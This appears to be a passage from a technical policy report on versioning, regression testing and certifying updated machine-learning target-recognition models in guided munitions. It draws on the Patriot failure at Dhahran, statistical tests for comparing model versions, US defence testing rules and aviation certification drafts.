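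On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, attributes the failure to the way the software handled time. The system's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. Converting the count to seconds lost a little precision, and the error grew the longer the battery ran. After 100 hours it was 0.3433 seconds, enough to make the radar look for the Scud 687 metres from the right place.

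The computer scientist Skeel writes in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that this explanation is incomplete. The radar needed only the time between two pulses, so if both times were wrong by nearly the same amount, subtracting one from the other would remove almost all of the error. Skeel found that engineers had added a more accurate conversion routine while adapting the old software to fast ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places where the program needed it.

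The old routine multiplied the clock count by a 24-bit version of 0.1, which is too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose two pulses arrive one second apart after 100 hours, at 360,000 and 360,001 seconds. The old routine gives 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567, and the difference is correct to about a millionth of a second. Because only part of the code had been corrected, the program could use the new routine for the later pulse and the old one for the earlier pulse. The difference would then be 360,001 − 359,999.6567, or 1.3433 seconds, which is wrong by about a third of a second.

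GAO does not mention the partial correction, and Skeel cites only "further inquiries" as his source for it, without naming anyone. But his account, unlike GAO's, explains why the errors did not cancel. He also reports serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so correct tracking might not have saved the barracks.

Being able to trace changes in code protects against errors only if someone does it thoroughly. In this case, engineers could have searched the program for every conversion of clock time and found the places that still used the old routine, but they evidently missed some. Traceability did help afterwards, when GAO's staff examined the machine instructions that caused the error and checked the Army's correction by redoing the key calculations. If a retrained model began to misjudge lorries, the developer could not find the fault in its weights by inspecting half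 a dozen places, as in a program, and could check a repair only by testing the model on more images.

Dhahran also shows that knowing which version a weapon has may not be enough. On 11 February, the Patriot project office received data from Israel showing that the system lost accuracy after running for 8 hours. The office released corrected software on 16 February and warned users on 21 February about "very long run times", without saying how long was too long. GAO calculates from the Israeli data that the system would lose its target after about 20 hours. The new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, crews could have restarted the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. An accurate list of installed versions would have shown that Dhahran still had the old software, but the crew also needed to know that they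 should restart the system.

### Three meanings of "the same version"

People may call two versions the same because their files are identical, because the developer used the same training recipe, or because they behave alike on an agreed test. The table applies each definition to three ordinary events.

| Event | Identical files | Same training recipe | Same behaviour on an agreed test |
|---|---|---|---|
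| Repeated training run with a new seed | Different | Same, unless the recipe includes the seed | Similar average accuracy, but different answers on some images |
| Same weights on a new chip | Same trained weights, but often a different converted file | Same, unless the recipe includes conversion | Unknown until someone tests the new chip |
| Rollback to the previous version | Same, if the whole package goes back | Same | Same on the old test, if the camera and chip have not changed |

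Comparing files is quick and gives a definite answer, but it covers only the files, not the camera or the chip. The definition can also be too strict. If a tool writes the current date into the file each time it saves the model, two copies with the same weights saved on different days count as different versions.

Under the recipe definition, models made with the same recipe count as the same version, even though they may behave very differently, as the 50 radar models of Rainey and colleagues did on steep-angle images. If the recipe also fixes the seed, the software libraries and the order of every sum, repeating it should produce the same file, but then the definition adds little to comparing files as a way to identify a version.

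Behaviour matters most to people near the target, but whether two versions behave the same depends on what the testers compare. Two models trained with different random seeds would usually pass a test that compares average accuracy and fail one that compares every answer. Models that give identical answers may still differ in their scores. Suppose the threshold for classifying an object as military is 0.8, and two models give a civilian lorry scores of 0.75 and 0.20. Both classify it as "not military", but if an update lowers the threshold to 0.7, the first model will classify it as military. Testers can catch this difference by comparing scores as well as answers.

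Small permitted differences can also add up. If the programme office counts a new model as the same when no more than 0.5 per cent of its answers differ from its predecessor's, ten successive updates could each pass and together change up to 5 per cent of answers. To prevent this, testers should compare each new model with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that went through full testing.

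No single definition of a version is enough for a weapon. Auditors can use file identity to check what is installed, and engineers can use the training recipe to help investigate an error. Only a test on the actual chip and camera shows how the version behaves, and only for the kinds of image in the test.

### Going back to the previous version

Rollback means reinstalling an earlier approved version after an update causes problems. It is the only repair that needs no new training run, but the developer must have kept the old files. Repeating the original training may not recreate them if someone has deleted training footage or replaced the computers used.

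To restore an earlier version, technicians have to reinstall the whole package. Suppose version 12 introduced a new model that gives lower scores, so the developer lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6. If technicians reinstall only the old model, it will run with the new threshold, a combination nobody would have tested or approved. In the earlier example, the same drop in threshold made the munition classify many more civilian vehicles as military.

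Rolling back an update doesn't reverse other changes made since it was installed. The munition may have a new camera that the old model has never been tried with, and crews may have learned which errors the new version makes. Rollback also brings back the fault that the update fixed. If the update enabled the munition to recognise tanks covered in tyres, the old version will miss them again. Rollback is also a security risk, because an attacker who can reinstall old software could choose a version with a known flaw. A munition should therefore accept an older version only if it is on a current list of approved ones.

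### What the record of a model must contain

The Department of Defense (2025) lists the rapid pace of configuration changes as one reason testers struggle to generalise from particular tests of AI. A test result is of little use later unless the record identifies exactly what the testers ran. For the munition, the record must include at least the following.

| Part of the record | What to keep | What is lost without it |
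|---|---|---|
| Data and labels | Every image and label, the labelling instructions, the split into training, validation and test sets, and reasons for deletions | Whether a missing vehicle type or a wrong label caused an error |
| Code and settings | Exact training code, step size, batch size and stopping rule | The ability to repeat the procedure |
| Seeds | Every seed and what it controls | The ability to get the same weights again |
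| Libraries and training hardware | Software versions, number and type of chips, and whether sums ran in a fixed order | The cause of rounding differences |
| Pretrained base model | Its file, origin and known training data | Whether the developer inherited a fault |
| Conversion | Converter version, number format, calibration images and operations left at full precision | The link between the trained weights and the file on the munition's chip |
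| Installation | Thresholds, image-processing software, camera, chip and any other models in the weapon | The reason identical weights give different answers |
| Selection and testing | All candidate runs, the reason for choosing one, and its score on every test image | Whether other runs had the same fault |

An engineer can test whether the record is complete by using it to rebuild the installed file. To explain an error, the engineer has to train more models, as in the earlier comparison of models trained with and without the tyre pictures. The engineer can do neither if the developer has kept only the weights.

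Storage is a practical obstacle. At an assumed 2 gigabytes an hour, the 500,000 hours of drone footage mentioned earlier would take up a petabyte (a million gigabytes), so copying it all for every version would be wasteful. The developer can instead store each image once and save, for each version, a list of the images and their labels at the time. This works only if nobody later overwrites or deletes an image on an old list.

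### Cryptographic fingerprints

Lists of this kind usually identify each file by a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the fingerprint. The function's design makes it impractical to construct a different file with the same fingerprint.

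The developer can fingerprint the weights, the converted file, the settings and every training image. The developer can then fingerprint the list of image fingerprints to get one short number for the whole dataset. When technicians load the munition, they can compare its software's fingerprint with the approved one. The developer can also sign the fingerprint with a secret key, and the munition can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature shows that the key's holder released the file and that nobody has altered it since.

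A fingerprint contains no information about how a model behaves. If one weight changes in its last decimal place, the new fingerprint differs from the old one as much as an unrelated model's would. A matching fingerprint also does not show that the model works well, because a model trained on data in which ambulances were mislabelled still has a valid fingerprint.

Fingerprints of the data and the weights don't prove that the weights came from training on that data. A developer could list the fingerprints of 100,000 images and supply a model trained on something else. To check, someone has to repeat the training run or rely on records made automatically during it. An attacker who controls the software that calculates a munition's fingerprint can also make that software report the approved fingerprint, so an auditor should read the munition's memory with separate equipment.

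### When the supplier keeps the data

US rules already call for much of this record. DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), requires test plans to state when, how and how often developers train the models. The plans must also use data and model versioning to show how the inputs and outputs of AI components have changed. Programmes must supply a data card, which describes how people collected and labelled the data, and a model card, which describes the model's performance and limits. These cards are summaries, so an engineer could not rebuild a model from them. Test organisations must support ways to return to earlier versions or "safer modes" if a fielded system performs badly.

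The manual also makes the programme manager responsible for giving testers the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights. Test organisations are to help shape contracts that give them access to the developer's configuration management network, training and validation data, trained weights and training settings. These provisions don't specifically mention seeds, library versions or conversion settings, so a programme office would be wise to add them.

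For software in general, the Department of War requires a list of components, a verifiable history of how the developer built the software, and a cryptographic chain of custody. Its rule on AI records covers models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This clearly includes an AI tool that writes code, but it is less clear whether it includes the images used to train a model inside a munition.

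A supplier may refuse to hand over its training data because the data is valuable or because someone else owns it. The manual says the independent test set must have no examples in common with the training data. Without the training data, testers can still run the model on their own images, but they can't confirm that the two sets don't overlap, and the model may score well on images it was trained on. The supplier could instead share fingerprints of its images, which would reveal exact copies without revealing the pictures. They would not reveal near-copies, such as the next frame of the same video.

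The government also becomes dependent on that supplier. The Systems Engineering Guidebook warns that without the technical data or the rights to it, it is often difficult or impossible to give the work to anyone but the original manufacturer. It adds that rights to a part do not necessarily include rights to the equipment or processes used to make it. Similarly, a government that owns the munition's weights may have no right to the labelled images used to train them. Another company could train the weights further on new footage, but without the old images the model might lose its ability to recognise ordinary lorries.

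The guidebook advises programme managers to decide before awarding the contract which data and rights they need, and to order each data product by name. For the munition, they would have to name the labelled images as well as the weights.

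## Testing an updated model before release

The munition's developer has retrained the model on pictures of tanks covered in tyres and recorded how it did so. Before the new version is released, testers have to find out whether it recognises the disguised tanks and whether it has become worse at anything else.

### What repeating the old tests can show

Regression testing reruns the tests that the previous version passed. With hand-written software, a single failure usually means that a programmer has broken something, but almost every retrained model has some negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A rule that allowed none would block nearly every update, so the programme office has to decide in advance how many of each kind it will accept. It can still require zero negative flips on a short list of test cases, such as 200 clear pictures of ambulances.

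If the new version passes, that is very weak evidence about how it will classify kinds of vehicle missing from the test set. Suppose lorries carrying tracked diggers make up 1 in 5,000 vehicles where the army is fighting, and the new model classifies half of them as military. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen vehicles has a 55 per cent chance of including none of these lorries, and a 74 per cent chance of revealing none of these errors. If the army's munitions then examine 100,000 vehicles, they will misclassify about ten of these lorries.

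Testers have to look for edge cases deliberately. The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing names combinatorial testing as one method, in which testers list the conditions that matter and test combinations of them. Five vehicle types, four backgrounds, four kinds of weather and three camera angles give 240 combinations, but 20 well-chosen images can cover every pair of conditions, such as a tractor in snow or a tank in fog. The method covers only conditions that testers have listed. If nobody lists a vehicle's load as a condition, the images may not include a lorry carrying a digger.

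The manual also suggests judging a test set by how much it differs from the training data and how closely it matches the place of use. A set with many unusual vehicles that the munition will never encounter might score well on the first measure but badly on the second.

### Whether an improvement is real

On the 10,000 labelled images in the earlier example, the new version corrects 230 errors and makes 180 new ones, which raises accuracy from 95.0 to 95.5 per cent. Testers can use McNemar's test to judge whether the new version would also be more accurate on other images of the same kind.

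The test ignores the 9,590 images on which the versions agree, because these give no information about which version is better. If the versions were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. In 410 tosses, one would expect 205 gains, with a standard deviation of √410/2, or about 10. The actual 230 is about 2.5 standard deviations higher. McNemar's test uses the square of this figure:

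χ² = (gains − losses)²/(gains + losses) = 50²/410 ≈ 6.1.

If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear about 1.4 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.014). The improvement is therefore probably real, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points. Running both versions on the same images strengthens the evidence. If testers had run each version on a separate set of 10,000 images and got the same two accuracies, p would have been about 0.10.

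The 10,000 images include 50 of civilian vehicles with unusual loads. The number of these classified correctly falls from 46 to 38, because the new version gets ten wrong that the old version got right, and two right that the old version got wrong. The new version would therefore treat 12 of the 50 as military, compared with 4 before. Since the two versions disagree on only 12 images, testers can calculate the exact probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance. Twelve coin tosses have 4,096 possible sequences, and 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them contain two heads or fewer. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p = 158/4,096, or about 0.039.

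Anyone can confirm the ten losses by running the two versions on those pictures again. The p-value concerns loaded vehicles that the testers have not photographed.

The result for loaded vehicles is weaker evidence if the testers found it by checking many subsets. Suppose they checked 20 separate subsets, such as vehicles at dusk or in snow, and the two versions were in fact equally good on all of them. The chance that at least one subset would show p below 0.05 could be as high as 64 per cent. A common correction divides 0.05 by the number of subsets, which gives a threshold of 0.0025, and the result for loaded vehicles would not pass. With 12 disagreements, it would pass only if all 12 were losses.

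Testers can avoid much of this problem by writing down the important subsets before they see any results. If they notice a suspicious subset afterwards, they should collect new images of it. If 200 new images of loaded vehicles showed losses and gains at the same rates, there would be 40 losses and 8 gains, and p would be far below 0.0025.

A strict significance threshold can also hide harm. If an update gets five answers wrong that the old version got right, and improves none, p is 0.0625, so a subset in which fewer than six answers change cannot show a significant decline at the 0.05 level. A programme office that released every update that showed no "significant" decline would miss most problems with rare vehicles. For errors that could kill civilians, it makes more sense to require evidence that the new version is not worse, and to have a person look at every new error.

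All these calculations assume that the images are independent. If the 50 images show only five lorries, with ten images of each, the ten losses could all come from one lorry. In that case, testers should count lorries rather than images.

### Inspecting the disagreements

Differential testing runs similar programs on the same inputs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. For an update, the programs compared are the old and new versions of the model. If the model can give only two outputs, one version must be wrong whenever they disagree.

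Testers can measure how an update changes a model's accuracy without labelling every test image. If they run the old and updated models on 100,000 unlabelled frames and the two disagree on 4.1 per cent of them, people need to label only those 4,100 frames to calculate the change in accuracy, because frames on which the models agree don't affect it.

Some disagreements between the old and new models are intended. The developer should state beforehand which answers ought to change, so that testers can concentrate on the other disagreements. The 410 disagreements in the labelled set might divide as follows.

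| Kind of vehicle | Images | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks covered in tyres | 300 | 150 | 5 |
| Other military vehicles | 4,700 | 40 | 115 |
| Civilian vehicles with unusual loads | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| Other civilian vehicles | 4,950 | 38 | 50 |
| Total | 10,000 | 230 | 180 |

The update does what the developer wanted, but on the 9,700 images without disguised tanks there are 80 gains and 175 losses. Accuracy on those images has fallen by about one percentage point, and a split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance. The overall improvement therefore depends on how many disguised tanks are in the test set. An army whose enemy disguises only one tank in a hundred with tyres might be better off with the old version.

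Testers can also create new inputs. The manual mentions fuzz testing, which feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. For the munition, testers could darken or blur a picture of a lorry, or digitally add a load to the lorry, until the two versions of the model give different results. The altered pictures don't need new labels because they still show a lorry.

Differential testing can't find errors that both versions make, because it only lists disagreements. The labelled set contains 270 of these shared errors, more than the 180 new ones. Two models trained on mostly the same images tend to share mistakes that come from those images, such as misidentifying a class of vehicle that labellers marked wrongly. Testers still need labelled images to find these errors.

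### Why a test set loses its value

A developer who sees test results will use them. If testers report that the model fails on lorries with diggers, the developer will add pictures of such lorries to the training data, which is desirable. But if the developer adds the pictures used in the test, the next version may get those right without having learned anything about other diggers.

The same thing happens more slowly when the developer sees only the total score. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good versions with a 5 per cent error rate and tests them on the same 1,000 images. Their scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, by Jordan's rule of thumb. The best of the 20 will score about 0.9 points above the average by luck, so a developer who picks it will report a false improvement.

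In the extreme case, someone could work out every label in a test set from scores alone by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose or fell. Adjusting a model for months to raise one score has a similar effect, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to withhold an independent test set, which guards against this. The withheld set is meant to grow over time and represent realistic operations. Developers and testers share a separate set so that they measure the model in the same way, and a trusted agent helps build and maintain the test data.

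But the manual also says that testing may include repeating the training phase until the model reaches the required performance. This is risky if the developer judges every attempt on the same images. Suppose the requirement is 95.5 per cent on 1,000 images, and training runs average 95.0 per cent on them with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Each run has about a 16 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten runs passes is about 82 per cent. The developer can repeat training as often as necessary, as long as testers judge the chosen model on images that were not used to choose it.

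Testers also use up their withheld images. To get a fault corrected, they usually have to show the developer some of the images that revealed it, and those images then move to the shared set. If testers reveal 200 of 5,000 withheld images after each weekly release, none will be left after 25 weeks. A programme that updates its model often therefore needs a steady supply of new labelled images for testing as well as training.

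### How many trials it takes

Testers often want to show that failures are rare. Let p be the true probability of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that p is below some limit, the testers need enough trials that a weapon exactly at the limit would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time:

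(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05/ln(1 − p).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5.8 per cent | 50 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 29,956 |

To show with 95 per cent confidence that an updated model's failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without a failure, so showing a rate ten times as low takes ten times as many trials. Showing a rate below 1 per cent takes 299 trials if there are no failures and 473 if there is one.

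Even a perfect score on the 50 loaded vehicles would have shown only that the error rate on such vehicles was below about 5.8 per cent. Each condition, such as snow or dusk, also needs its own test images. If the programme office wants an error rate below 1 per cent in each of ten conditions, testers need about 300 images per condition, or 3,000 in total, with no errors.

How long testing takes depends on what counts as a trial. If the munition's chip can process 20 images per second, it can go through 10,000 images in under nine minutes. Flights against real vehicles take far longer. At ten a day, 299 flights take a month and 2,995 take most of a year. Stored images can't entirely replace flights, because flights also test the effects of vibration and a moving camera, as well as the steering. But 3,000 frames from one flight don't count as 3,000 trials, since neighbouring frames show nearly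 the same scene.

### When earlier results still count

Testers would never finish if they repeated every trial after every update, so they need grounds for reusing old results.

| Change | Earlier results that still apply | New testing |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | The model's saved scores | Recount the answers at the new threshold |
| New converter | Tests of the warhead, motor and fins | Compare the old and new files on the same images |
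| Retrained model | Tests of the warhead, motor and fins | Regression and differential tests, withheld images and some flights |
| New camera | Tests of the warhead, motor and fins | New images from that camera, then flights |

Testers can sometimes reuse results for the model too. Every input that the new version gets wrong is either one that the old version also got wrong or a negative flip. Therefore

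new error rate ≤ old error rate + negative flip rate.

Testers can measure churn, the share of cases on which two versions disagree, without labels. The negative flip rate can't exceed churn, because every case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong is also a disagreement. If the old version made no errors in 2,995 independent trials, its error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. If an engineer then converts the same weights with a new tool, and the two files agree on all 29,956 independent images from the same conditions, churn is probably below 0.01 per cent. The new version's error rate is then probably below 0.11 per cent. The first two limits each have 95 per cent confidence, so their sum has at least 90 per cent.

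This calculation is usually of little use for a retrained model. If the new version gets 1.8 per cent of cases wrong that the old version got right (the negative flip rate), the upper limit on the error rate rises from 0.1 to about 1.9 per cent, which removes nearly all of the assurance from the old trials. The method also fails if the comparison images differ from the conditions of the original trials. For example, two versions can agree on every image taken in summer but disagree on images with snow.

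Another way to preserve earlier results is to put some safety functions outside the model. Engineers could write a simple program that stops the munition from attacking anything beyond a set boundary, whatever the model's output. If an update doesn't change this program or its connections, the old tests of it still apply. The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems recommends a method of this type, called runtime assurance. Such a program can keep the munition inside an area, but it can't identify civilian vehicles there.

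### What US rules require

The United States has published unusually detailed rules on testing weapons that use machine learning. The Department of Defense's manual, which took effect in December 2024, mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and generative AI, which produces text or images. The manual covers the munition's recognition model, but not any steering the munition learned by trial and error in a simulator.

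The manual tells testers to consider that repeated training on the same inputs may produce different models, but does not specify how many training runs to test. A sensible reading is that test results apply only to the set of weights tested, and that a new training run needs its own tests even if the data has not changed. Testers must also consider the effects of compressing or converting a model.

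For weapons already in service, the programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational testing, but the manual leaves the choice of criteria to the programme. For the munition, they could include any new weights, a new camera, churn above an agreed limit, or use in a region that the test images do not cover. A programme could also comply with criteria so loose that retraining rarely triggers a test. Test plans must explain how changes in performance relate to earlier testing, so someone at least has to justify reusing old results.

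The other main text is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The 2012 version expressly required a regression test of the software after any change that followed initial operational testing. The test had to confirm that critical safety features still worked and identify any new "operating states".

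The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the 2012 version and no longer uses the term "regression test". It still requires testing to check that changes have not degraded critical safety features, using the best methods the department has and automated tools where feasible. It also gives more discretion to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees such testing. The 2012 version required testing of every new or revised operating state, while the 2023 version requires it "as directed by" the director. The 2023 directive also requires monitoring for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests.

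The directive defines an operating state as a variable or list of variables that reflects the system's status. A state transition matrix describes which states can lead to which others. This approach suits hand-written control software. For example, a munition might have the states "searching", "tracking", "attacking" and "aborted", and the matrix would show that it can go from tracking to attacking but not from aborted to attacking. If a programmer adds a state or a new transition between two states, testers know what to examine.

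Retraining does not change the munition's operating states or the possible transitions between them. The munition can still go from searching to tracking to attacking, but now for different vehicles. On a narrow reading, the provisions on new states do not apply, because the new model adds no operating state. A very broad reading would treat every possible image as a separate state, but a greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many to test.

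Testers could make the diagram of the munition's states useful by recording how often the munition moves between them under named conditions. The share of civilian vehicles with unusual loads that it would begin to track as targets has risen from 8 to 24 per cent, which is a change in the weapon's behaviour even though the diagram looks the same. On any reasonable reading, the directive's general requirement to test changes covers retraining, but its more specific provisions give testers little help in deciding what to test.

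The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI states that comprehensive testing in the traditional sense is no longer feasible for many AI components. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a program has some property. For example, an engineer might prove that no small change in brightness can alter the model's answer for a particular picture. Such a proof covers more cases than any number of trials, but only for the property and pictures the engineer chose. The September guidebook adds continuous testing and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the weapon fail. Programmes don't have to follow either guidebook.

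The directive's text may have changed since 2023. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered an update by 3 September and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to bring its other relevant policies into line, which could change the testing manual.

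### The dispute over speed

There is a serious military argument for less testing before each update, because the enemy's disguise keeps working until the update arrives. Suppose an army fires 200 munitions a week and a tenth of them encounter only a disguised tank, which the current model doesn't recognise. A month's delay would waste about 80 munitions and leave those tanks free to fire. They may kill soldiers while testers wait for a clear day to fly the last trials.

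The White House memorandum makes a general case for rapid deployment. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, while competitors field their own systems. Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that AI moves so quickly that a new policy can be out of date six months later. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive treats fast updates as partly a safety measure. It requires officials to verify, before they approve certain autonomous weapons for fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

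In a June 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, objected that weaker safeguards and less rigorous reviews could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians. He also warned that if an American weapon killed people in an allied country, that country might restrict US access to its bases or airspace, so an adversary might try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. An enemy who learned that the new version confuses loaded lorries with military vehicles could do this without hacking anything, by arranging for more of those lorries to be near the munitions.

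Not everyone who worked on the directive expects the update to weaken it. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technology. He trusts the military to prioritise reliability, since soldiers have little use for weapons that don't work. His argument is stronger for munitions that fail to attack tanks than for those that hit civilian lorries, because crews will quickly notice the first failure but may never learn of the second.

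The memorandum calls for both rigorous testing and speed, and some kinds of test allow both. A computer can compare two versions on 10,000 stored images in minutes, so there is no good military reason to skip that comparison, even in an emergency. The slow parts are running flight trials, collecting pictures of rare vehicles and labelling them by hand. Programmes can do much of this work before an update exists, by building a withheld test set of images of civilian vehicles and booking time on a test range. The Department of Defense's manual requires testing to keep pace with model development and tells testers to automate as much as they can.

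Some updates will have to go out before the test flights are complete. In the tyre example, a commander might accept the new version for a front where disguised tanks are common and few civilians remain, while units elsewhere keep the old one until testing ends. This creates a mixed fleet, which brings its own problems. The commander needs to know about the ten new errors on loaded vehicles, because the decision depends on how many of those vehicles are in the area.

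Speed also depends on how many people and test ranges are available. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation cut to 46 people, about half its previous size. Under the 2023 directive, that office decides which changes need further testing. With fewer people to examine them, either updates wait longer or more of them are released with less scrutiny.

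The White House memorandum would add some testing capacity. It required a plan within 90 days for access to computing resources, which should include an AI test range if Congress funds it. It also gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing AI, including systems already in service. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year had already called for something similar, a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses.

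Congress may also make some testing rules harder to change. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that a committee approved new provisions in 2026. NOTUS reported in June that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving such weapons and to share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. For the munition, those details would be most useful if they included the errors each update introduced as well as its overall accuracy.

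## What a certificate can cover

Once testers have finished with the new version, an authority has to decide what to certify. It could certify one exact set of weights, so that the next version needs a new certificate. It could certify a training procedure and accept any weights it produces that pass a fixed test. Or it could agree in advance on a range of changes that the developer may make without asking again.

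### One exact set of weights

The developer freezes and converts the model, then gives testers the same file that the munition will carry. Testers run it on the munition's chip and camera. If the results are good enough, the authority issues a certificate that lists the file's cryptographic fingerprint, the threshold, the chip, the camera and the test conditions. Technicians compare fingerprints before they load a munition, and any change to a listed item invalidates the certificate.

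The evidence fits the claim closely, because testers examined the same software that is in the field. But certifying each version takes time. The Air Force centre described earlier aims to decide on an ordinary change proposal within 90 days. If certification took as long, a developer who released a version every week would finish about a dozen more before the authority had dealt with the first, and the munitions would meanwhile keep failing to recognise tanks covered in tyres. Defenders of this approach can reply that testers can reuse many earlier results, but test flights and new labelled images still take time, and that delay matters most when an update is urgent.

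A certificate can also go out of date while the weights stay the same. If the enemy starts using tyres to disguise its tanks a month after certification, the weights file still matches its fingerprint, but the munition finds fewer tanks. The certificate therefore needs an expiry date and a statement of the region, season and kinds of vehicle that the tests covered.

Civil aviation is moving towards certifying frozen models. SAE and EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, are drafting the first common standard for aircraft systems built with machine learning. According to their presentation of the draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not adapt afterwards. The presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

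The first issue also leaves out the most dangerous uses. Aviation ranks functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft covers only level C and below. These levels concern aircraft rather than people near a target, but a model that chooses what to attack would be hard to place at C or below. The committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December.

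Aviation regulators start from the assumption that the model stays fixed. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) compares the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA's guidance concentrates on a static model under configuration control. The applicant must show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it. If the computer later changes, the old certification does not automatically carry over, and the applicant must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat. The FAA's first approvals are for models that nobody updates after deployment. In an early trial, the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on what evidence would support a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who can ignore its recommendations.

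EASA (2026) has proposed a new issue of its guidance that adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. The guidance could still assume a frozen model, because a developer can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and then fix its weights. In a paper for a conference in September, EASA (2026) noted that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, and suggested that authorities ask applicants how they will detect declining performance after deployment.

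### A training procedure, and the precedent of ammunition

To get a certificate for a procedure, the developer writes down the rules for collecting data, the training code, the stopping rule and the conversion method. The authority has the developer run the procedure several times and tests every resulting model. If the models are good enough and similar enough to each other, the authority certifies the procedure together with an acceptance test. Testers then apply that test to each new set of weights. Weights that pass can go into munitions, and the developer records and discards the rest.

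Armies have long accepted ammunition in a similar way. A factory makes shells in lots, which are batches produced from the same materials under the same conditions. Firing a shell destroys it, so inspectors can't test them all. They fire a random sample and accept or reject the whole lot on the result. A sampling plan has two numbers, the sample size n and the largest acceptable number of failures c. If a share p of a large lot is defective, the chance of acceptance is

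P(accept) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to c,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k shells out of n. Suppose inspectors fire 80 shells from a lot of 10,000 and accept the lot if no more than two are duds.

| Share of duds in the lot, per cent | Chance of acceptance, per cent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 |
| 3 | 57 |
| 5 | 23 |
| 7 | 8 |

If only 1 per cent of the shells in a batch are duds, the factory runs a 5 per cent risk of having the batch rejected. If 5 per cent are duds, the army runs a 23 per cent risk of accepting it. Firing more shells reduces both risks.

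For the munition's software, the training procedure corresponds to the factory's process, each training run corresponds to a lot, and the copies loaded into munitions correspond to the shells. Unlike firing a shell, running a model on test images doesn't use it up, so testers can examine the result of every training run. They don't need to sample the copies, because these are identical. They would still sample the cameras and chips, which vary from one munition to the next as shells do.

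The comparison is much weaker for what inspectors can learn from a sample. Suppose a shell should leave the gun at 800 metres per second, and the speeds in a lot have a standard deviation of 4 metres per second. Inspectors who fire 80 shells can estimate the lot's average speed to within about 0.9 metres per second, with 95 per cent confidence. If the speeds follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of the unfired shells will be within 8 metres per second of that average. The inspectors know that speed matters, and the shells' speeds vary around a specified value.

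Two models can meet every written specification and still differ on inputs that nobody thought to specify. All four radar models that Rainey and colleagues examined in detail would have passed an acceptance test requiring 93 per cent accuracy on held-out simulated images, but the best was right about three times as often as the worst on steep-angle images. Testing on a larger sample of the same simulated images would have measured accuracy on those images more precisely without revealing the difference at steep angles.

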